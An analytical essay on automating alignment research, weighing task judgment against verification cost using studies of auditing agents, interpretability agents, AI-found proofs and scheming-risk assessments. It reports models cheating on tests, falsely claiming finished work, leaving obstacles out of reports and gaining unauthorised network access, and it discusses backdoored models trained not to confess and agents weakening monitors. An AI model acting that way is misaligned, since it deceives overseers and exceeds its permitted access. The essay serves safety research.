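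The maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so expert review is inconsistent as well as expensive. Replacing a test with an expert can therefore remove one kind of error and add another. METR could partly correct for this because it had human-written changes to compare with, but someone reviewing a new kind of safety argument may have no such comparison.

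Wentworth is even more sceptical about measurements in AI research. In a comment collected in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, he writes that he assumes by default that any experimental machine-learning paper doesn't measure what its authors think it does. That is probably too harsh as a general rule, but METR's results show how easily people could make this mistake with a popular benchmark.

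### Noticing what is missing

A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research gave an example from biology. They had found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and thought the lower figure instead measured how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers, so someone has to notice the hidden assumption. The reader concluded that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual insight, which an AI trained mainly on experimental results might not acquire.

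Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Suspecting that the 1-millisecond figure measures the wrong thing takes insight, but people could probably test that explanation if an AI suggested it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but people could evaluate it with mathematics and experimental predictions. This is an argument for sorting tasks by how hard they are to verify. Carlsmith accepts that the work takes judgment but denies that this settles whether people can evaluate it.

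The reader then raised a harder problem, which is that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a key idea, but if the AI says the paper looks good, they can't check that nothing is missing. Language models had already failed to mention a basic confusion in theories the reader showed them. Someone had asked Christiano a similar question about code. People can fix each flaw an AI reports and then ask for another, but when the AI stops finding flaws, they still need a reason to believe that none remain.

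Another reader suggested rewarding an AI heavily for raising useful considerations, hoping it would eventually cover everything important. A more modest aim would be for the AI to mention everything relevant it knows, or to overlook little more than human researchers do. The critic replied that this plan relies on an assumption nobody can verify. Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is deliberately withholding ideas, the problem resembles getting an AI to suggest a more efficient design for a language model. The critic roughly agreed and added that companies will want AI that is good at conceptual work because ordinary science also needs such work.

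Carlsmith's comparison works well for finding new methods but less well for assessing safety. An AI that missed 10% of the important considerations could still be an excellent source of ideas, because people can use a good design even if the AI overlooked a better one. But it could be dangerous as a reviewer of a safety argument, where an overlooked weakness can make the whole conclusion wrong.

People can sometimes estimate how many flaws a review has missed. Suppose two reviewers read the same paper separately. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on the first reviewer's list. If the reviewers are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second reviewer probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. But if the reviewers tend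 to miss the same flaws, as two copies of the same AI model easily could, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of the total will be too low.

### Judgment per test and judgment per output

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that scientists don't all need good judgment. Some people can tell from indirect evidence that a theory such as plate tectonics is right, while others can't. Those with better judgment then collect more direct evidence until the rest have to accept the theory. In a field like philosophy, where nobody can collect such evidence, bad ideas survive much longer. The commenter concluded that what matters is how easily people can verify progress. Carlsmith agreed, but wanted to explain what makes verification easier, and named experimental feedback and formal methods among the most important factors.

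The designers of a good test do much of the judging in advance. Suppose experts spend 100 hours designing and validating a set of tests, and agents use them to score 1,601 methods, the number in Chen and colleagues' experiment. That comes to less than four minutes of expert judgment per method. Without such tests, an expert who had to study each method for two hours would need about 3,200 hours.

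Cognition, an AI company, has tried to turn maintainers' judgment into a reusable test. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped the company write criteria for deciding whether a change is good enough to accept. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out in June, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. Written criteria can make expert standards easier to apply, but someone still has to compare the scores with maintainers' decisions on new changes to check whether the criteria capture what maintainers care about.

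Experts can also review a sample. METR's maintainers read only 296 AI-written changes, but anyone who uses the benchmark can estimate from their decisions roughly how much to discount a high score. A sample can't show which of the remaining outputs are bad, and it is a good guide to new outputs only while they resemble the old ones. If a new model makes different mistakes, or agents learn to exploit the test, experts have to review another sample, though far less often than once per output.

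For some tasks, very little of the judgment is reusable. A reviewer of a safety summary can use a checklist as a reminder to look for shared assumptions, but must still judge whether these ten papers share one and how much it matters. The disagreements among the researchers who scored proposals for TASTE suggest that choosing between research agendas has the same difficulty. Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest in the parts of alignment research that resemble philosophy or predictions about the distant future. He thinks it very possible that this makes alignment research inherently harder to automate than capabilities research.

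Verification cost is therefore the better guide when people can build most of the judgment into a test and reuse it many times. When they have to judge each output afresh, checking consists mostly of expert judgment, and both ways of sorting tasks give nearly the same answer. Christiano's point about recognising flaws still helps somewhat here, because an AI critic could list assumptions that the ten papers might share, and a reviewer could consider each one without having to think of it first. But the reviewer would need enough judgment to tell a serious objection from a trivial one, and couldn't take an empty list as proof that the argument was sound.

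## The two framings applied to kinds of safety research

Most safety research falls between a training method that a program can score and a safety summary that experts have to judge afresh. Carlsmith divides research into three domains according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text or how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or formal proof by the time they need an answer, so they can only think and argue.

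Carlsmith expects evaluation to get harder in that order. A number needs little interpretation. Scientists often disagree about what an experiment means, but they have a good record of settling such disagreements, which he attributes to repeated experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Sciences with less of either tend to struggle more. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Disagreements persist in philosophy, politics and forecasting the distant future. A forecast has a right answer, but it arrives too late for anyone who has to act on the forecast.

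Carlsmith places much of alignment research in normal science and thinks it has advantages over biology, because researchers can read and change anything inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Conceptual alignment research includes formal definitions of agency, threat models and overall strategies. A topic can move from one domain to another. Researchers could once only argue about whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training, but now they can run experiments on it. Carlsmith's concern about conceptual work is that people won't be able to tell when AI has done it well. He doesn't claim that AI will be worse at it, since he already finds frontier models decent at philosophy and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

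He hopes that agents doing work that is easier to check can improve the methods people use to evaluate work that is harder to check. For example, agents could run many experiments on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers could keep a recent string theory result out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from another field can use the model to reach it. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to estimate how it will do on problems that nobody can check. Better interpretability might also show whether a model is really trying to do good work.

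This plan ultimately depends on extrapolation. A method that works in string theory, where someone knows the answer, might fail on a research strategy, where nobody does. The experiments can be slow. Africa writes that Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has gone slowly despite a very strong team and automation. The team ran into problems that were hard to anticipate, such as panels of judges whose verdicts were too closely correlated. Carlsmith accepts that even the case for trusting the first AI alignment researchers is partly conceptual, though he is cautiously optimistic that building them won't require major advances that nobody can test.

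His domains sort research roughly by verification cost. Normal science includes both half-hour and month-long training runs, and a single project can contain work from all three domains, so it helps to compare particular tasks.

### Training fixes, tests and audits

Suppose the task is to stop a small model from abandoning true answers when a user disagrees. Choosing a method takes tactical taste, so sorting tasks by judgment would leave that choice to people and only the implementation to agents. Sorting by verification cost would give agents both, because half an hour of training and a set of automatic tests show whether a method works. Chen and colleagues' agents outscored the best human idea on all seven faults where the two were compared, and separate teams of 12 agents improved models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on ten faults at once. These results favour sorting by verification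 cost, although people had to supply the tests.

Writing those tests falls somewhere in the middle under both framings. Someone building a test for sycophancy has to decide whether to include users who claim expertise, users who are upset, and questions with no clear answer. A person can read a sample of the questions and a model's replies in an hour or two, which will reveal a badly worded question but may not reveal a missing situation. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that 88% of the tests its agent built measured what they were supposed to. At that rate, a set of 20 would contain two or three that didn't, and someone would have to find them. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a program that generates tests without needing an answer key, though a researcher still has to know which behaviour to test for.

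An auditor searches for faults that nobody has identified yet. To measure how well agents can do this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing the model, and trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten to be right.

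With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual conversation format. Models trained on invented documents were much easier to audit. The hardest to audit were models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Success on these models averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

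The failures give some support to sorting tasks by how much judgment they need. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it was easy to check a guess against the evidence but hard to come up with the right one. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Agents read summaries that described this directly, but reported sycophancy instead. Agents given a simpler version of the text-continuation tool didn't use it at all in two-thirds of runs. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

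Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might make better guesses. A team could also run the agent many times and test every guess. For example, some conversations about foreign policy would show whether a model favours Russia. Easy checks can therefore at least partly make up for poor judgment when the task is to find a fault.

A claim that a model has no hidden faults is much harder to check. Suppose agents find a fault in 58% of audits. If the audits were independent, the chance of missing it five times in a row would be $0.42^5$, or about 1.3%. But some faults are harder to find than others. If agents find half of the faults 90% of the time and the other half 26% of the time, the average is still 58%, but the chance of five misses rises to about 11%, and nearly all the missed faults would be of the harder kind. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be even harder to find.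 Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour changes only a small part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find.

### Interpretability

A sparse autoencoder separates a model's activations into parts that interpretability researchers call "features". One feature may respond to text in Portuguese and another to property listings. A common task is to find the feature that best matches a concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to ten agents, using 131,072 features from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each of 20 concepts, an agent wrote test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues compared it with a feature that human experts had chosen.

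Three scores measured how strongly the feature responded compared with all the others, how well its responses separated texts that fit the concept from similar texts that didn't, and whether strengthening it made the model's output express the concept. The best agent, built on Kimi K3, averaged 65.82 across the three scores, against 85.56 for the experts' features. On separation, the best agent scored 92.91 and the experts' features 98.92, which means the agent's features responded more strongly to a matching text than to a similar text that didn't fit about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts'. The gap was much wider for changing the model's output, where the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features 57.75, equivalent to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

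One likely reason is that, while searching, agents could measure how a feature responded to text but couldn't test the effect of strengthening it. They did well on a property they could measure and poorly on one they couldn't, as sorting by verification cost would predict. The experts also had an advantage because some of their features came from a public collection that people already used to change a model's output. Letting agents test both properties would show how much of the gap comes from the missing feedback.

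Other mistakes look more like poor judgment. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for the Portuguese feature, it sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but the feature it submitted had responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Anyone who read the responses to all three sentences could have caught this mistake in seconds. On another task, the same model rejected a candidate feature for "cat" after noticing that it also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter".

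Labelling works in the opposite direction, with a researcher starting from a component and saying what it does. The task can look like routine description, so someone sorting by judgment might hand it over early, although Africa classes it as open-ended technical work. Someone sorting by verification cost would hand it over late, because a label can fit every example a reviewer looks at and still be wrong.

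In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 label components that earlier researchers had already studied. Most were attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point in a text. The agent proposed several explanations for each component, ran experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another AI model then checked whether the agent's description matched the published one. The results looked competitive with human work. But a simpler system, in which the model read a fixed set of experimental results once and then answered, did about as well.

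Agreement with the published labels was a poor check. Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks, so it could give the expected answer without learning it from an experiment. Some of the labels were also doubtful. Researchers had called one component a "previous-token head", which attends mainly to the word or part of a word just before. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 other passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that described this component more accurately than the experts would have scored lower.

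Testing that label took little work once someone doubted it. Finding a better one is harder, because the component may do one job in the sentences the first researchers studied and another job elsewhere. Haklay and colleagues suggest checking whether components with the same description can stand in for each other inside the model. This doesn't require an expert's opinion, but two interchangeable components could share the same wrong description. There are also too many labels for an expert to check easily. At ten minutes each, the 131,072 features that Tan and colleagues used would take about 11 working years.

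### Mathematical theory

Some alignment researchers want mathematical guarantees as well as experiments. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a theory of agents that the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is developing. The group hopes eventually to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Part of the theory concerns which sequences a fast program can learn to predict with few mistakes.

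*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) reports that AI agents answered one of Kosoy's open questions. The paper compares two ways to describe a long string of letters briefly. One interleaves shorter strings by taking a letter from each in turn, so that abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. The other copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later evenly spaced positions. For a string $x$ of length $n$, let $\mathrm{ZLC}(x)$ be the size of its smallest description by interleaving, and $\mathrm{ARC}(x)$ the size of its smallest description by copying.

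Kosoy had a fast predictor that makes few mistakes whenever ARC is small. If ARC were never much larger than ZLC, the predictor would also do well on every string with a short description by interleaving. Kosoy had proved that ARC exceeds ZLC by a factor of at most about $n^{1/3}$, and asked whether this was the best possible limit. The agents proved a lower one:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(x) \le 2n^{1/4}\,\mathrm{ZLC}(x).$$

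They also proved that no smaller power of $n$ works for all long strings. For a string of a million letters, the guaranteed limit falls from about 450 times ZLC to about 63 times. But the factor must keep growing this way for some strings, so researchers can't get the guarantee they wanted for the predictor by comparing ARC with ZLC.

Finding the proofs took several rounds. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, first showed that the factor could grow about as fast as $n^{1/6}$, and Claude Opus 5.5 later raised this almost to $n^{1/4}$. Mayer chose the questions, asked for better exponents and simpler proofs, and decided which proofs to use. Claude agents also wrote a version of the new argument that passed Lean. Codex audited the full paper four times and found errors in it three times, so a draft that looked finished could still contain mistakes.

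Mayer also compared the main definitions and theorems in Lean with the text. This guards against what *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls "semantic hallucination", where an AI-written formal version passes the checker but has the wrong meaning. *Lean Atlas* also describes software that narrows down which parts a person has to read.

Someone sorting by judgment would expect AI to take over a task like this late. In March, Africa tentatively expected well-defined theory to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning. Combined with his forecast for specified execution, this would put nearly complete automation between March 2027 and March 2028. The November 2026 paper and the proofs OpenAI released in October suggest that he was too cautious, though one paper doesn't show that automation is nearly complete. Part of his reasoning still holds. He reported an argument that theory may be slow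 to automate because it is hard to verify whether someone has turned a problem into the right mathematics, and in this case Kosoy had already done that work.

Agents may fail to find a proof even when checking one is easy. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 9 of 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems up to $300 for each of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

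GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each, counting all attempts, including failures, at $300 per attempt. The same calculation gives about $12,000 each for the 9 solutions that Tsoukalas and colleagues found. Both are modest prices for a new mathematical result. OpenAI solved much more famous problems that autumn with far larger searches. Easy checking makes it affordable to keep trying, but people still can't predict how many attempts a problem will need.

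### Precise questions and threat models

Lean can't check whether a mathematical theory of agents describes the AI systems people will build. Carlsmith therefore counts attempts to formalise agency as conceptual research, even when they use a lot of mathematics.

Africa gives the example of defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to build a test for it. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while hiding a different goal. Another example is deciding what a model's "persona" is. It could be a pattern that the model's behaviour keeps returning to, a hidden variable that explains many of its answers, or a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition would lead to different experiments.

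Suppose an agent defines deception as a model stating something that its internal activity represents as false. A critic can reject this definition in a minute, because a model can also deceive people with misleading truths, and it can state falsehoods without deceiving anyone when it writes fiction. The agent can repair the definition, but the new version needs fresh criticism, and a definition that survives a month of criticism may still miss an important case.

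Threat modelling has a similar difficulty. An agent might have to work out how research agents inside a company could weaken the systems that monitor them, and which route the company should block first. Researchers can test some routes on an isolated copy of those systems and score dated forecasts once the dates arrive. But they can't confirm that the list of routes is complete, and some of the most informative tests would be unsafe. Africa thinks most people are bad at threat modelling. He makes an exception for the AI Futures Project, but its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, described an entirely human-driven method when asked how he did it.

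Both framings put this work late in the order of handing tasks to AI, so it can't show which framing is better. There is also no good measure of how well agents do this work. The closest is TASTE, on which models barely beat guessing, but they only have to choose between finished proposals, and the answer key consists of opinions.

Past research could provide a better test. Researchers could give an agent a worry as people described it ten years ago and compare its definitions of that worry with those that later led to useful experiments. They would have to keep the intervening years out of its training data, as in the forecasting tests Carlsmith suggests. Someone would still have to judge which definitions had been useful, but they would have much more evidence than anyone had at the time.

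### Where the two framings disagree

The table gives the author's assessment of nine tasks. "Early" and "late" describe when each way of sorting would hand the task to agents.

| Task | Judgment it seems to need | Cost of checking | Sorted by judgment | Sorted by verification cost | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train out a known fault | Medium | Low, with good tests | Middle | Early | Beat the best human ideas |
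| Write a test for a named fault | Medium | Medium | Middle | Middle | 88% measured the right thing |
| Find a hidden fault | Medium | Low once found | Middle | Early | Found 35.5% to 58.0% of the time |
| Declare a model free of faults | Medium | Very high | Middle | Late | No good measurement |
| Label a component | Low | High | Early | Late | Competitive, but the answer key was poor |
| Make routine experimental choices | Low | Often high | Early | Late | No good measurement |
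| Prove a stated conjecture | High | Low, with Lean | Late | Early | Settled open questions |
| Make a vague worry precise | High | High | Late | Late | No good measurement |
| Rank threats or set strategy | High | Very high | Late | Late | No good measurement |

The two framings disagree most clearly about proofs. As with the Unique Games Conjecture, a person had already asked the question that Mayer's agents answered, but the agents produced the proof even though it required invention.

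A defender of sorting tasks by judgment could say that labeling components always took more judgment than it seemed to. This is probably true, since a careful researcher has to think of everything else a component might be doing. But if people learn how much judgment a task takes only after agents fail at it, they can't use that to decide which tasks to hand over. They can measure verification cost beforehand, for example by mixing wrong labels with right ones and recording how many of the wrong ones a reviewer catches and how long the review takes. They can still underestimate it, though. Comparing an agent's labels with published ones seemed to be a quick and reliable check, but Haklay and colleagues examined the published labels more closely and found that it was not.

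Routine choices can be even harder to check, because researchers may not think of them as choices. Tan and colleagues had to combine a feature's responses to individual words into one score for a whole text, and could use either the largest response or the average of the three largest. On the Portuguese task, using the average raised the separation score from about 94 to 100 for the feature GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen, and from about 85 to 92 for the one Claude Opus 4.8 had chosen. Both increases are at least as large as the six-point gap in separation between the best agent and the experts across all 20 tasks.

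Tan and colleagues had a good reason to use the average, because a single borrowed Portuguese word in an English text can produce a large response, and they also reported the results of the alternative. An agent could make dozens of choices like this without mentioning any of them. A reviewer would need ten more runs of the experiment to test ten two-way choices one at a time. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs, or about three weeks on one processor at half an hour per run.

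Tasks in the same subfield can differ widely in how much judgment they need and how hard they are to check. In interpretability, training a sparse autoencoder with given settings is routine, and a program can measure how accurately it reproduces the model's activity. Finding a feature that makes a model write in Portuguese takes some ingenuity, but anyone can see whether it works. Labelling a component looks routine, but an expert may need days to check the label. To conclude that a model contains no mechanism for deception, a researcher would have to rule out mechanisms that nobody has thought of. A funder who decided that agents were ready to do interpretability would be giving them all four tasks.

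The same is true of theory and audits, so people have to divide the work within each project. Mayer let agents find proofs that Lean could check, then personally compared the main definitions with their intended meaning. In an audit, agents could search for faults and demonstrate any they found, while people decided whether a search that found nothing was thorough enough.

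## How honest errors survive when checking is costly

A search that found no faults usually becomes evidence in a safety assessment, alongside many other results that nobody has fully checked. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if every agent working on it was trying to help. They worry that developers might fail to align a model but be confident that they have succeeded. They set aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research, or where everybody knows that nobody has found a way to align the next model.

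Their argument starts from developers' need for an assessment that shows a low risk and is calibrated. Someone's estimates are calibrated if the bad outcome happens in about 1% of the cases where they put the risk at 1%. If the new model will itself do research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model's successor.

To produce the estimate, someone has to decide how much each proxy reveals about the model's real behaviour, how to combine results that may share a weakness, and which lines of research deserve resources. Bowkis and colleagues consider all of these tasks hard to supervise, so they expect people to approve some wrong answers. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, though this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. In alignment, an overoptimistic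 assessment could go unnoticed until the disaster it failed to predict. AI agents would therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, but rewarding them for human approval would partly train them to repeat people's mistakes.

So far, people have discovered their mistakes about AI models without a disaster. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests, because a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet. It then tightened its test environments. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently write down what they intend or deceive people in obvious ways. Their argument is mainly about later models, whose work will be harder to judge.

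### Errors in a single result

An experiment can be honest and well run and still mislead people because it measures the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every conversation about suicide. It would do very well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people in a crisis. Scores can also change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the answers. Someone who reads only the score in a long assessment would miss these problems.

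An agent can also claim to have achieved more than it did. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, models overstating unfinished work, and cheating on tests. These faults seem to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

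Newer models haven't clearly improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions may be harder to catch than false claims because the report contains no statement about the obstacle for a reviewer to check.

Impossible tasks matter in research because many research ideas cannot work. Suppose an agent falsely reports success on 29% of impossible tasks and succeeds on 90% of possible ones. If 20% of its tasks are impossible, about 7% of its reported successes are false. If it is exploring new ideas and 80% of them can't work, the share is about 56%. The real rate of false reports in research may differ from 29%, but the calculation shows why an agent that is reliable on routine work may be much less reliable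 on open questions.

The people who measured these rates knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every claim of success as false. A researcher who asks an agent whether a new training method works doesn't know the answer in advance.

A mistake in a measurement can also spread. People currently define most of the scores that agents try to raise, such as the share of the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own. If one of these scores has a hidden flaw, every later project that tries to raise it will inherit the flaw.

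### Ten good papers and one bad assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper in it is right. A developer wants to know how likely it is that a model that passed ten tests is scheming. This depends partly on how likely a scheming model would be to pass them, but also on how likely scheming seemed before the tests.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers all give favourable results. A safe model would always produce a favourable result, and a scheming model would do so half the time. Let $L$ be the probability that a scheming model produces all ten. Then

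$$P(\text{scheming}\mid\text{ten favourable papers})=\frac{0.1\,L}{0.1\,L+0.9}.$$

If the papers are independent, $L=1/2^{10}$ and the remaining chance of scheming is about 0.01%. Now suppose they all share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that the results would be favourable anyway if it is false. Then $L=0.2+0.8/2^{10}$, or about 0.2, and the remaining chance is about 2.2%. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200.

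More papers of the same sort barely help:

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 2.2% |

After about five papers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption. Testing the assumption and reducing its chance of being false from 20% to 2% would cut the chance of scheming to about 0.23%. Splitting the ten papers between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being false, would cut it to about 0.56%. Either would reduce the risk far more than another ten papers on the same assumption, though the extra papers would look more impressive in a count of favourable results.

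Reviewers have to identify shared assumptions themselves. Bowkis and colleagues trace these assumptions to agents that may have the same parameters and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and methods and concepts used across a whole field. Some are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others don't show up when a reviewer compares papers two at a time. If two fair coins are tossed, knowing one result doesn't help you predict whether they match, but knowing both tells you. Similarly, errors in three papers can be dependent even when the errors in any two are independent.

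Dependence between papers can also appear suddenly. Many papers may reasonably assume that a model can't influence its own training to preserve its goals. If the next model can, their conclusions could all fail together. An assessor who had carefully estimated how the papers were related for the previous model would then be using the wrong estimates.

Relying on fewer papers makes these relationships easier to work out, and an agent could choose the most important papers. But the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice, which is also hard to check.

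### How many errors people catch

All of this applies to human research too. Bowkis and colleagues claim that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones, so it helps to know how well people catch human errors. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent a fictitious paper with ten major errors to reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

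For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They had planted nine major errors in each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

At 2.6 out of nine, a reviewer catches about 29% of major errors. Three independent reviewers would still miss about 36% of them, and more if they overlooked the same ones. These studies probably underestimate what reviewers can do, because someone who has found two good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to list the rest. Even so, people who hand research to AI are replacing a system that already misses many serious errors, so undetected errors in AI work don't by themselves show that it is worse.

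### Are AI errors harder to catch?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that they are, one of which is optimisation pressure. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose it starts with 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now find 18 errors instead of 100, so the agent seems to have improved by 82%, but they still miss 82 errors, down from 100.

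Besides removing errors, training may teach a model new ways to hide them, which this example leaves out. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but they get feedback on perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, whereas training can adjust a model after many thousands of scored attempts. The mechanism is therefore plausible and has some support, though the evidence mostly concerns cheating on scored tasks rather than honest mistakes in research.

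The idea that AI makes alien mistakes has less support. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name that the model taking the test can see. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it. Models can also infer who wrote a text from subtle clues, and may recognise a test in ways that no reviewer would think of. But some strange mistakes are easy to catch, such as the empty answers that GPT-6 Astra reported as a finding in Epoch AI's trial. Once somebody discovers a strange habit, a program may be able to look for it in everything the agent has written.

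Correlated errors seem likely, because agents built on one model start out as copies of each other. Bowkis and colleagues also argue, without measuring it, that agents which learned from the same scorer will inherit its biases. The teams in Chen and colleagues' experiment proposed little more than one family of methods, but this may be because their agents shared findings, and agents can choose the same method without making the same mistake.

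If agents share faults, ten reports from copies of one model could all contain the same mistake, and an AI reviewer built on that model might miss it every time. Human researchers pick up each other's habits too, but they have different training and experience, so a second reader has a better chance of noticing what the first one missed.

The volume of AI-written papers has already strained the moderators of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers only if they had already passed peer review. It said that generative AI had made such papers quick to write, that many of the review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, and that its moderators didn't have time to pick out the good ones. The moderators decide whether a paper is suitable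 to post and don't check its findings in detail, so the change doesn't show how many errors they miss.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for security incidents in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how AI agents searched for records of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search led to a scan of roughly 141,000 records, which turned up three incidents. But the search had missed another set of records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found these records only while gathering material to share with METR.

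Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per record, a person would need more than 75 working years to review the 9.2 million, so people have to rely on AI for most of the checking at that scale. The original search shows how an error can survive because nobody looks in the right place, and why an outside reviewer is valuable.

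The remaining reason is that AI may produce arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Mathematicians have already accepted proofs they did not yet understand, because the program Lean had checked every step. No such program can check whether a new concept of honesty captures what people care about. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could follow even the method they called alien, so this reason is mostly a prediction about future research. It applies to arguments that people can neither follow nor check formally.

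None of this evidence directly compares AI errors with human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team asks an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to help find them. Researchers could add papers with typical human errors and see which kind reviewers miss more often. They would also have to include agents' unintentional errors, since deliberately hidden ones may be unusually hard to find.

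### A real assessment under review

Anthropic has published assessments of its models' misalignment since October 2025. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August 2026 assessment, which is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post adds that Anthropic also revised an earlier judgment about chemical and biological risks, after disclosing a gap in its screening that it had missed for eleven months.

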